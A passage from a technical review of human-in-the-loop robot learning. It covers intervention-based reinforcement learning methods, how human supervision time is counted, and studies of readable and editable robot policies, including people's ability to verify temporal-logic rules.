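Dreczkowski and colleagues traced 22.3% of MT3's failures on familiar tasks to retrieving the wrong demonstration, often because something partly hid the object. Another 23.9% came from errors in estimating the object's position. A kettle's spout is small compared with its body, so the system sometimes overlooked the spout and approached the kettle from the wrong side. An overlay would reveal this mistake before the arm moved. A 2 mm error would be much harder to spot, but could still make the robot push a plug into the rim of its socket.

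A robot may apply a stored lesson in situations where it is wrong. Suppose a plug sticks because of friction, and the robot saves the lesson "push harder when the plug stops". The next time, the plug may have stopped because it is misaligned, and pushing harder could bend its pins. *Teach and Grow* (2026) argues that people can correct an overgeneralised rule like this when it is written down, but that this is difficult when the experience exists only in a network's weights. This advantage depends on someone finding the rule and the model following the correction.

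In SEAR, agents saved code and notes in a library and used them on later tasks. One agent failed all ten test attempts to put a banana and a Rubik's cube in a bowl, then succeeded in all ten with a saved routine for gripping a banana across its long axis. But on the hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with another model's. Wang and colleagues warn that brittle routines and mistaken beliefs can carry over to later tasks, so a larger library isn't necessarily better.

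Some errors are hard to express in a note. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a robot tightening nuts stored the positions it reached in successful and stalled attempts, but these were only a few millimetres apart, so it couldn't tell from the coordinates which attempts to copy. In another failure, the agent judged from what it saw that a task was complete, contradicting one of its lessons.

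Developers can limit the clutter by deleting lessons. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a language model to merge duplicates and remove vague advice such as "verify before grasping". The model receives counts of how often the system retrieved each lesson and how often the next attempt succeeded. These counts are useful but don't prove that a lesson helped, since the attempt might have succeeded without it.

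Tasks that need continuous feedback are a more basic problem. Once MT3 starts replaying a motion, it can't respond if cloth bunches up or an object slips. LEXP checks the scene after every movement, but it failed every attempt at folding a towel and at sweeping debris into a dustpan. Jia's live agent folded a towel in all five attempts when it could make the folds one after another, taking 50.8 minutes on average. In one of the group's assembly runs, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and robot movement 24%. A person has time to read along at that speed, but an agent that spends so long planning between movements can't react in time if a plug slips.

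## Human corrections during training

In human-in-the-loop training, a person watches the robot and can take the controls for a few seconds when something goes wrong, such as a plug slipping. The attempt continues, and the robot gets a recording of what it should have done. The robot needs fewer trials because it doesn't have to succeed by chance, but the training requires human attention.

### How human input enters the learning update

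In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers on how people can teach agents. The main kinds of feedback are demonstrations, corrections, ratings and comparisons, and each is used differently in training.

A rating changes the reward. Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add it to the target that the value network learns to predict:

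target = r + r_H + γQ(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward and r_H is the person's rating. If there is no task reward until the plug is inserted, a rating of 0.1 for lining it up gives the robot a learning signal many steps earlier.

With comparisons, a person watches two attempts and picks the better one. A separate network learns to score attempts so that the scores predict these choices, usually with the formula

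P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

If two attempts have learned scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 73%. The robot then practises with the learned score as its reward. Each comparison gives only one yes-or-no answer, whereas five seconds of correction at 10 actions a second gives 50 examples of what to do.

Corrections also take less effort than full demonstrations, because the robot handles the easy parts of the task itself, as *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) points out. One way to use them is imitation. HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, trains the policy to copy the corrections. Reinforcement learning can instead treat them as experience to learn from, without requiring the robot to copy them. Arabneydi's group mix the two with a weight β:

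policy loss = −β · Q(s, a) + (1 − β) · (distance from the recorded action)²

With β at 0 the policy only imitates, and with β at 1 it only pursues reward.

### HIL-SERL step by step

HIL-SERL uses reinforcement learning. Once the success detector and the first demonstrations are ready, practice goes like this:

1. The robot attempts the task while the operator watches, holding a 3D mouse. The operator takes over when the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble.
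2. The program keeps two memories. One starts with the demonstrations and also receives the operator's corrections. The other receives everything that happens during practice.
3. Each update draws half its examples from each memory. If the first holds 4,000 steps and the second 40,000, the program uses each human step about ten times as often as each robot step.
4. The value network learns from the success signal, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimated values, even if no person ever demonstrated them.
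5. As the policy improves, the operator steps in less often and more briefly, and eventually not at all.

Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly taking over and finishing the task for the robot, especially early in training. This inflates the value estimates because the mistake that prompted the takeover appears to have led to a reward.

The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which had the same number of episodes and roughly as many interventions. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts.

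| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
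| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

Because HG-DAgger had similar human help, the difference must come largely from how HIL-SERL learns from that help. The corrections still mattered, since with 200 demonstrations and no corrections, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100% on a third task, flipping an object in a pan, which people can't usefully correct halfway through. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot failed every attempt at all three tasks.

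Later results show how much HIL-SERL's performance depends on the set-up. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, tested HIL-SERL on five tasks with varied starting positions. HIL-SERL scored 0% on picking up and inserting a plug, and its best score was 16.7%, on pushing a block into place. HG-DAgger beat it on every task, the reverse of the original finding. Training time is a plausible explanation. The group's own method, also called ReF-HIL, reached 90% on the plug task after 41 minutes, while HIL-SERL had originally needed two and a half hours for the similar USB task.

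ReF-HIL gets more from the same human data in two ways. It learns a separate estimate of the value of human actions and uses it as a floor, so the main value network can't underestimate them early in training. It also defines a region of actions close to the human ones. Training pulls the policy back if it leaves this region, but otherwise optimizes it only for reward. Its final success rates ranged from 91.7% to 100%. On a cable-routing task, adding a penalty for departing from human-like actions inside the region cut success from 90% to 45% after about 70 minutes, although each figure comes from a single training run. The region didn't always help, since removing it on gear assembly raised success from 95% to 100%.

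### Choosing which corrections to learn from

*E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for human help by leaving some recorded steps out of the policy's updates. It selects these steps by how they affect the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are. A policy that picks evenly among four moves has an entropy of 1.39, while one that picks the same move 97% of the time has about 0.17. If entropy falls too early, the robot stops exploring before it has found a good solution.

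For each recorded step, E2HiL estimates the effect as

c = −η · Cov(log π(a|s), π(a|s) · A(s, a))

where η is the learning rate, π(a|s) is the probability of an action, and A is how much better the action is than the policy's average. Reinforcing a good action that the policy already favours lowers entropy, and reinforcing a good but rare one raises it. In each batch, E2HiL ignores the 10% of steps with the largest effects, which could end exploration abruptly, and the 5% with the smallest, which teach the policy little.

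Across ten real tasks on two robots, the paper reports 24.9% higher success and 9.3% fewer interventions than earlier methods. The 24.9% seems to combine relative increases with percentage-point increases. On one robot, success rose by 45% relative to HIL-SERL. On the other, it rose by 17.5 percentage points, from 66.7% to 84.2%. Averaging these gains over their tasks, together with two smaller comparisons against another method, gives almost exactly 24.9%. The improvement on the second robot is substantial by either measure. Dropping the same share of steps at random did not match that improvement on the one task where the team tested it.

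"Interventions" here means the share of steps under human control. On the second robot it fell from 59.4% to 50.0%, so a person still controlled half the steps. In one test, human steps affected entropy about 50 times as much as the robot's own steps did. Most of the steps that E2HiL ignored came from people, and an operator can't tell which of their corrections the policy will learn from.

### When people step in

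Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that most methods waste information by learning only from the moments when a person intervenes. If someone watches the robot and leaves it alone, its actions were probably good enough. To use this, they model the decision to intervene:

P(intervene) = Φ((Q(s, a_h) − Q̂(s) − c) / σ)

Q(s, a_h) is the value of what the person would do, and Q̂(s) is the value of what they expect the robot to do. c is the effort of taking over, σ sets how unpredictable people are, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result of the calculation into a probability. If a robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar, with Q(s, a_h) = 0.9, Q̂(s) = 0.3, c = 0.4 and σ = 0.2, the chance of an intervention is Φ(1), or 84%. If the jar is plastic and Q̂(s) is 0.7, the chance drops to 16%.

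MILE trains the policy to match the corrections and also to make the observed pattern of interventions likely. A real robot arm learning to push a block through a tight hole reached 80% success after 12 attempts with corrections, but its starting policy, which couldn't do the task, had already been trained on 120 demonstrations. In most of the simulated tests, a program following MILE's own model decided when to intervene, which gave MILE an advantage. A study with ten people provides better support for the model, which predicted their interventions more accurately than a neural network did or than always guessing that they wouldn't intervene.

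Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model considers only the current moment, while people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that interventions were linked more to a lack of progress than to the quality of the robot's current action. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm for about 200,000 steps. The quality of the current action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened, but when they did, the estimated value of the state had stopped rising or had started to fall.

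Researchers built a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls and used it to rank six learning methods. The ranking exactly matched the one from real people, while simulated supervisors that stepped in after a single bad action or at random times produced different rankings. The researchers had tuned their supervisor on human data and compared just six methods, but the result is a reason for caution about methods tested only with simulated people.

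People's corrections were also worse than their demonstrations. Q-OIL therefore gives corrected actions a bonus to encourage the robot to try them, instead of treating them as correct. Ordinary Q-learning would pass a bonus of 0.5 back to the previous step as 0.485, rewarding the mistake that made the person intervene. Q-OIL prevents this with a second value network that never receives the bonus. The paper reports success rates 10 to 50% higher than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

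### Corrections without a supervisor

Liu and colleagues designed AutoSERL, their one-demonstration method, by listing the situations in which HIL-SERL needs a person and writing a rule to handle each one. These situations include the arm hovering in one place or continually moving away from its target. When the arm strays from the demonstration, the program checks the direction back to the path and skips the correction if it would undo progress. If the arm advances less than 5 mm in 20 steps near the target, the program treats it as stuck. Once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten corrections in an attempt, the program stops correcting it. When the team left the corrections on while training a robot to open a drawer, performance peaked and then declined.

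| Task | AutoSERL, minutes to 50 out of 50 | HIL-SERL, minutes to 50 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 | 6 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

One demonstration can replace most of the supervisor's work on tasks where the robot brings a held object to a single target. But Liu's group acknowledge that a single demonstration can't prepare the robot for many different kinds of failure.

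### Counting human attention

An intervention count measures only part of the operator's work. At E2HiL's average rates on the second robot, the operator steers for 30 minutes of an hour's training instead of 36. But someone has to watch for the full hour in both cases, so supervised time falls only if training finishes sooner. A useful report would list the number of interventions, the minutes of human control and the total supervised time alongside the robot trials.

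USB insertion shows how this can change a ranking. The practice times below are from Liu and colleagues. The other figures are based on these assumptions: a demonstration takes 30 seconds including the reset, choosing AutoSERL's recovery points takes 3 minutes, and the person who marks its attempts as successes or failures watches throughout.

| | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL |
|---|---|---|
| Robot practice | 6 min | 8 min |
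| Recording demonstrations | 10 min (20) | 0.5 min (1) |
| Choosing recovery points | none | 3 min |
| Watching practice | 6 min | 8 min |
| Total human time | 16 min | 11.5 min |

HIL-SERL needs less robot practice, but AutoSERL needs less human time when demonstrations are included. AutoSERL's human time falls to under 5 minutes if the person spends only 3 seconds checking the end of each of the 24 attempts. If the demonstrations already exist, HIL-SERL needs 6 minutes of human time, while AutoSERL needs 11 if the person watches every attempt in full. Demonstrations also occupy the robot arm, and counting them as robot time would put AutoSERL ahead on that measure too.

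Minutes of human attention also differ in value, because a technician who can mark successes may be easier to find than one who can spend six hours steering two robot arms to fit a timing belt.

### Tired, late and inconsistent teachers

A human teacher's attention is likely to lapse during long sessions. Metz's group include exhaustion among the conditions that affect feedback, and Arabneydi's group add mood, motivation and personal bias. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a teacher who steps in when the robot's accumulated errors pass a threshold. A distracted teacher has a higher threshold than a focused one, so they intervene late or never.

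When an operator intervenes late, the program can penalise the wrong actions. ReF-HIL lowers the estimated value of up to ten actions before each intervention, which is one second of movement on its robot. If the operator reacts within half a second, the mistake is probably among them. But if the operator looks away and intervenes three seconds late, the mistake happened about 30 actions earlier, and ReF-HIL instead penalises later actions, some of which may have been sensible attempts to recover.

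*GAINS* (2026) handles inconsistent timing by predicting a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. The robot explores more cautiously when the range is wide. *ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots, which are harder to steer, and assumes that corrections vary in quality.

The intervention rate can fall during training because the policy is improving or because a tired operator has stopped paying attention. Researchers often plot this rate and treat a decline as a sign of improvement. They can distinguish the two causes by testing the policy without an operator, as the HIL-SERL and ReF-HIL studies both did.

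### Influence over training and insight into the result

An operator can strongly influence the training of these policies without being able to see what they have learned. HIL-SERL's trained policy is still a neural network that works from camera images. If the robot stops jamming the plug after twenty corrections, the operator knows that its behaviour has changed, but not which image features it now relies on.

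A readable log of corrections may not describe the finished policy. In Q-OIL's human data, the finished policies preferred different actions, with values at least as high, in states where people had made corrections. A person might have grasped an object from the left, for example, while the robot learned to grasp it from the right. Methods that let the policy improve on imperfect corrections can greatly reduce the practice a robot needs, but the more freely the policy departs from the corrections, the less readers can learn about it from the log.

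Luo and colleagues looked for structure in what HIL-SERL had learned. For the memory card task, they added small random changes to the policy's actions and measured how much the estimated value varied. The states the arm visited most formed a funnel leading to the slot, and within it the estimates became increasingly sensitive to the exact action. An engineer can learn from this where precision matters, but not how the network recognises the slot. The analysis is also post-hoc and would work equally well on a policy trained without human input.

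Arabneydi and colleagues list transparency among the advantages of human-in-the-loop training, calling it "an intuitive and transparent approach". They make the claim in one bullet point and don't test it in their experiments, which measured how often simulated drones stopped an attack. During training, the advice came from a hand-written algorithm and another trained agent. A human took part only in later tests.

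The claim is reasonable if it means that people can see what advice they give, or that someone who has watched a robot for hours can anticipate its behaviour. Researchers could test the second idea by asking operators, before and after they supervise the robot, to predict its actions in new situations. That would test simulatability, which the drone study didn't measure.

One of the study's examples shows the difference between controlling an agent and understanding it. Two enemy drones acted as decoys while a third headed for the restricted area, and the trained drones chased the decoys. When a human operator helped to direct the trained drones, they stopped the attack. The operator could correct the mistake by watching the screen, without learning anything from the network about which other decoys the drones would chase.

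## Teachers who can see and change the robot's policy

Unlike the operator in the drone study, a teacher who can read a robot's policy might find a faulty rule and fix it once, instead of correcting the same behaviour each time it appears. Readability would then reduce the number of trials and corrections the robot needs, but only if people understand what they read and can act on it.

### Robots that show what they are unsure about

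Early work let teachers see only a little of what the learner was doing. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) used "transparency" to mean the ways a learner can communicate its internal state. Drawing on research into child development, they recommended gesture, gaze and hesitation.

Their test was Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a person uses rewards to teach a simulated cook to bake a cake. The learning algorithm applied each reward to the cook's last action. But Thomaz's thesis *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006) reports that 15 of 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, probably to tell the cook to use it next. The algorithm then reinforced whatever the cook had just done instead. People also change how they give rewards as they learn how the agent works, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*.

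Thomaz then gave players a separate way to direct the cook's attention to an object. With this guidance, the cook needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task, according to the research-summary site CogSci Summaries. In another version, the cook looked at the objects it might use before acting, and looked for longer when it was less certain. Players who saw this gave more guidance when the cook had many options and less when it had few.

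Seeing the cook's gaze thus led teachers to shift their effort to the moments when the cook most needed help. But the 39% saving came from the guidance, since neither group in that comparison saw the gaze.

*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* describes a robot that indicates which action it currently rates as correct. In two user studies, one with a virtual character and one with a real robot that used its gaze, this feedback could improve the teaching and the teachers' understanding of the robot. For example, if the robot looks at the wrong cup, its teacher can step in before the arm moves. But the teacher learns only about that one choice and has to guess the rule behind it.

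### Marking what matters in an image

A teacher can also explain things to the agent. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a rating of "bad" doesn't tell an agent why its action was wrong. With their method, EXPAND, the person also marks the objects that matter, such as a stop sign when a car should brake. It works as follows:

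1. Every few episodes, the program replays one of the agent's recent attempts.
2. The trainer rates actions as good or bad and marks the relevant objects. An object detector draws boxes around likely objects, so the trainer mostly has to deselect the irrelevant ones.
3. The program makes several copies of each rated image and blurs everything outside the marked boxes by varying amounts.
4. The network trains on the original images and the blurred copies, as well as on the ordinary task reward.

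The human input adds two terms to the training loss:

L = L_A + 0.1 L_I

The advantage loss, L_A, makes the network's Q-values agree with the trainer's ratings. If an action is rated good, the loss is the highest Q-value in that state minus the Q-value of the rated action. If an action is rated bad, the loss applies only when that action has the highest Q-value, and it pushes that value below the next-best action's by a set margin. Suppose a driving agent's Q-values are 0.8 for accelerating and 0.6 for braking. If the trainer rates braking as good, the loss is 0.2. If the trainer rates accelerating as bad and the margin is 0.05, the loss is 0.8 − (0.6 − 0.05), or 0.25.

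The invariance loss, L_I, trains the network to ignore the blur:

L_I = average of |Q(s, a) − Q(f(s), a)|

Here f(s) is a blurred copy of the state s, and the average covers all the copies and all the actions. If blurring the roadside lowers the value of braking from 0.6 to 0.5 and leaves accelerating unchanged, L_I is 0.05. The network can reduce this loss by relying less on the roadside. (The paper's printed formula would blur the marked boxes instead, but its text and example image show that this is a slip.)

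Guan's group tested EXPAND on five tasks. They compared it with the same training without the marks, and with DQN-TAMER, an earlier method that also learns from ratings.

| Task | Objects marked as relevant | Result with EXPAND |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi, a grid world | Taxi, correct passenger, destination | Nearly optimal with 35% less data |
| Pong | Ball and both paddles | Nearly optimal with 35% less data |
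| Enduro, a driving game | Player's car, lanes, cars ahead | Scored over 60 after 80,000 steps; DQN-TAMER needed 120,000 |
| Asterix | Player, nearby enemies and targets | Scored much higher than DQN-TAMER |
| Montezuma's Revenge, first room | Player, nearby monster, ladder and key | Beat DQN-TAMER but did no better than ratings alone |

The paper reports needing over 30% fewer human signals. The program collects ratings at fixed intervals, so an agent that learns in fewer steps also needs fewer ratings. However, the results in the table come from a simulated trainer, in which previously trained networks supplied the ratings and hand-written code marked the objects.

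Only the Enduro agent had human trainers, who worked for up to 30 minutes per run. On average they gave 2,405 plain ratings, or 2,026 ratings with marks. If they used the full time in both cases, each marked rating took about 19% longer. Needing 30% fewer ratings would then save only about 17% of the trainer's time. EXPAND still clearly outperformed plain ratings under the same time limit, though each method had only three runs.

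The benefit seems to come from the person's knowledge rather than the extra images, because blurring or cropping without the marks didn't help and worsened performance on some tasks. Guan's group also tried training the network so that a heat map of its attention matched the marked boxes, but that version failed to learn a usable policy on any of the five tasks.

The policy that EXPAND trains is still an unreadable network, so the trainer has to guess what the agent is getting wrong. By reading a decision tree, Delfosse's group found that Pong agents can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the EXPAND tests, the simulated trainer marked both paddles as relevant, so the program never blurred the opponent and the invariance loss did not train the network to ignore it. A trainer who had read the tree would have known to leave the opponent unmarked.

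### A cooking partner that people can edit

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people read and rewrite an agent's policy. They used Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which two players share a score for making and delivering soups.

An earlier neural partner shows why editing might help, since the person playing with it could see what was wrong but had no way to change it. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the person tried to save walking by passing ingredients across the central counter. After the person put down the first ingredient, the partner stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the person gave up on this and worked separately, as the partner did, the team scored 40.

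For the main study, Paleja's group trained partners for two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass items to each other. Optional Collaboration is larger and lets each player work alone, but sharing ingredients makes it easier to produce soups that mix onions and tomatoes, which earn 50 points, while single-ingredient soups earn 30.

### Training a large tree and keeping a small one

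The readable partner was a decision tree that branches on 13 yes-or-no facts, such as what each player is holding. Its leaves give probabilities for whole actions such as "get an onion", and a route planner works out the steps. As with SYMPOL, the tree keeps its yes-or-no branches throughout training.

Small trees were difficult to train directly. Paleja's group tried sizes from 8 to 256 leaves in Forced Coordination, and the larger trees scored higher. They therefore trained trees with 256 leaves, then removed every branch the agent could never reach, a step they call contextual pruning.

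Suppose the program stores "the pot is full" as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If training has moved the threshold for this question to 1.3, the answer is always no, so the program can delete the "yes" branch. It can also delete a question that repeats one higher in the tree, because the answer is already known. The pruning algorithm works down from the top of the tree, keeping track of the values each fact can still take.

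Contextual pruning deletes only unreachable branches, so it doesn't change the policy. That makes it safer than Ringer and Tokic's pruning, which can remove a rarely used branch that matters. Contextual pruning left two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other. An eight-leaf tree could have represented the two-leaf policy, so the small trees must have scored lower in Forced Coordination because the search was difficult, not because they lacked capacity.

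A tree with two leaves has only one decision point, so it is about as short as a policy can be. Its actions are still partly unpredictable because each leaf contains a set of probabilities from which an action is drawn at random. Paleja's group used probabilities because trees with one fixed action per leaf did not train as well.

### The neural partner's head start

The neural partner trained with 96 simulated teammates of varying skill, while each tree trained with a single partner. The table gives average scores in simulation, before the participants played. The last two rows show scores for simple programs that controlled both players.

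| Policy | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network | 403 | 295 |
| Hand-written, working separately | not reported | 306 |
| Hand-written, sharing ingredients | not reported | 408 |

The network scored 28% more than the tree in the first kitchen and 72% more in the second. Comparing people who played with the network to people who played with a tree therefore can't separate the effect of readability from that of starting skill, a confound Paleja and colleagues acknowledge. The difference in training partners is a second confound, because experience with many teammates might help an agent work with strangers whatever form its policy takes.

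The hand-written programs show that a readable policy can do well in this kitchen. A fixed strategy for sharing ingredients, which a person can follow, beat both learned policies without any training. The trees' low scores are therefore better evidence that good readable policies are hard to learn than that readable policies can't perform well.

### What editing and viewing achieved

Fifty people took part, ten in each of five conditions. Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen and tried to get the highest score in the last round.

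| Condition | Partner | What the player saw between rounds | How the partner changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The tree | The player edited it |
| Automatic updates | Tree | The updated tree | Up to five minutes of further training |
| Viewing | Tree | The tree | No change |
| Hidden tree | Tree | Nothing | No change |
| Neural network | Network | Nothing | No change |

Editing helped in Optional Collaboration, where editors scored significantly higher in the final round than people who could only view the tree. This comparison avoids the confound because both groups started with the same policy. Teams with a neural partner usually scored even higher, but their lead over the editors in this kitchen was not statistically significant. With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

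In Forced Coordination, the neural teams' best rounds were significantly better than those of all four tree groups, but several editors beat the highest neural score in the third and fourth rounds. The editors' average dropped after the first round and then rose again, so four rounds may have been too few to show how much editing could improve their scores.

Seeing the tree without being able to edit it gave no measurable gain over playing with the same tree hidden, possibly because a tree with one or two questions reveals little and players may have worked out its behavior during the first round. Viewers also had no other way to correct their partner, so the study doesn't test whether a teacher who has read a policy gives better demonstrations or ratings.

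Some of the gain from editing may have come from people writing a new policy by hand. Editors could build a tree with up to 16 leaves on top of an original with two or three, which is enough to replace the trained policy almost completely. They had only three rounds of play, or 600 time steps, before their last edit, but they had unlimited time to make changes, and the score doesn't count that work.

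The automatic updates used a model of the player's behaviour, fitted to the recorded rounds, as a training partner. In Optional Collaboration, the group with automatic updates and the group that edited the tree both improved significantly over the four rounds, and the other three groups didn't. A tree can therefore be adapted without a human editor, although the automatically updated teams still scored well below the neural teams.

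Editing also suited some participants better than others. Those who already knew about decision trees scored higher in Optional Collaboration. Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 28. Participants found the editable partner more fluent to work with than the hidden tree, and their overall impressions of it did not differ significantly from their impressions of the neural partner.

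### Foreseeing what a rule allows

Paleja's editors could try a change and see what happened to their score. Someone who approves a robot's rules before it moves has to foresee every result. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities may change over time. G means "always" and F means "at some point". Suppose a robot must reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one square of an opponent. An engineer writes:

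F[0, 30] (robot at goal) and G[0, 20] (distance to opponent > 1)

The second rule expires after step 20, so the robot could wait until step 21, pass right next to the opponent and still satisfy the formula. Someone who imagines a direct 15-step route will probably miss this and approve the formula. To find the error, the reader has to look for the worst route the rules allow.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules like these for a capture-the-flag game. For each of 30 cases, participants decided whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or were impossible to satisfy. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

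The participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. Participants approved rules too readily, and when the rules allowed a loss, most of their answers were wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants stopped checking once they had found one winning plan.

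Participants who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable or made similar claims. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

Making people work through examples didn't solve the problem. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 55 participants, reduced the choice to valid or invalid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some participants had to draw three winning routes before approving a set of rules, or one losing route before rejecting it. In one of these groups, a program also checked whether each route obeyed the rules.

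| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with automatic checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing nearly doubled the time. Without the automatic checks, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. Both studies used an abstract game and a single session, and most participants were new to the task, so people with months of experience on one robot might do better. But the rules were far simpler than those a real robot would need.

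Organising rules in a hierarchy may make them easier to understand. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a survey of 25 people with a technical education, who read rules for a robot arm that sorts blocks. They understood the hierarchical rules more accurately and quickly than the same rules in one flat formula. However, the researchers excluded people who scored poorly on the questions, so the result applies mainly to readers who already understood the logic.

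### Teaching people to predict a robot

People can also learn a policy by watching the robot. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) borrowed a technique from mathematics teaching in which pupils explain and correct a wrong answer. The study measured simulatability directly by asking people to predict a robot's route in new situations.

The study used two simulated robots. One was a taxi that delivered packages and was penalized for every move, with a larger penalty for driving through mud. The other could reach its destination with a smaller total penalty by picking up a skateboard. After watching correct demonstrations, 39 people practised in one of three ways. The first group predicted the robot's route, and the second also explained their prediction. The third saw a wrong route, explained the error and then gave the right one.

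The wrong routes came from mistakes earlier learners made. For example, many thought that mud carried a smaller penalty than two extra moves, so they sent the taxi through mud when it should have gone around. Everyone who answered a practice question incorrectly then saw the correct route next to their own.

The data supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The type of practice had no significant effect on predictions, either immediately or when 30 people took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, and the group that only made predictions got slightly worse. Narayan treats this as a sign of better retention, but the difference was not significant. He estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

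The written explanations were more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, such as whether a detour was worth the extra moves. These 15 generally made better predictions than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. This suggests that showing the robot's trade-offs may be more useful than showing more of its routes. It doesn't show that teaching people to reason about costs would improve their predictions, since those who already understood the task may have found such reasoning easier.

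### Conditions for useful editing

Paleja's results suggest that people should start with a readable policy that already works well. Someone whose partner starts at a score of 171 has to spend much of their effort catching up with the network. In that kitchen, engineers could instead give people the hand-written strategy and let them adapt it. On other tasks, they could copy a strong network into a tree, if the tree keeps enough of the network's performance.

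The teacher must also be able to act on what they read. For example, an engineer who changes a force threshold in a decision tree should be able to test the new version immediately. Paleja and colleagues suggest simulating the edited policy or checking it for logical errors before the next round. They also suggest letting people describe changes in ordinary language, which could help those who aren't used to decision trees.

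Simulations should include the cases that people tend to miss. Hurley and colleagues propose a program that automatically finds behaviour close to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic suits this because it can measure how narrowly a route satisfies a formula. If the limit on force is 10 newtons and a simulated insertion peaks at 9.8, the margin is 0.2 newtons. The program could show the engineer the permitted insertions with the smallest margins, so that they don't have to rely on imagining a typical one. Nobody has yet shown that this improves people's judgement, and on a real robot the method would depend on an accurate simulator.

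Judging one example is probably easier than judging everything a rule permits. Siu's group reanalysed an earlier study in which people decided whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula, and found that those people were right more often than the participants in the group's own study. The comparison isn't exact, because the people in the earlier study had training in logic and only two possible answers.

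*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) relies on this kind of judgement. The teacher labels example runs and answers questions in plain language, and the program works out the formula. In the goal-and-opponent example, the program could ask, "May the robot pass next to the opponent after step 20?" The answer would settle whether the second rule should end at step 20 or step 30, so the teacher wouldn't have to spot the difference in a formula.

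Developers should also check whether a readable display improves the teaching. They could give two groups of teachers the same starting policy and the same means of correcting it, but show the policy to only one group. They would then count how many robot trials and minutes of human work, including reading time, each group needs to reach a set success rate. Paleja's study came closest to this, but some participants could only view the tree, not correct it.
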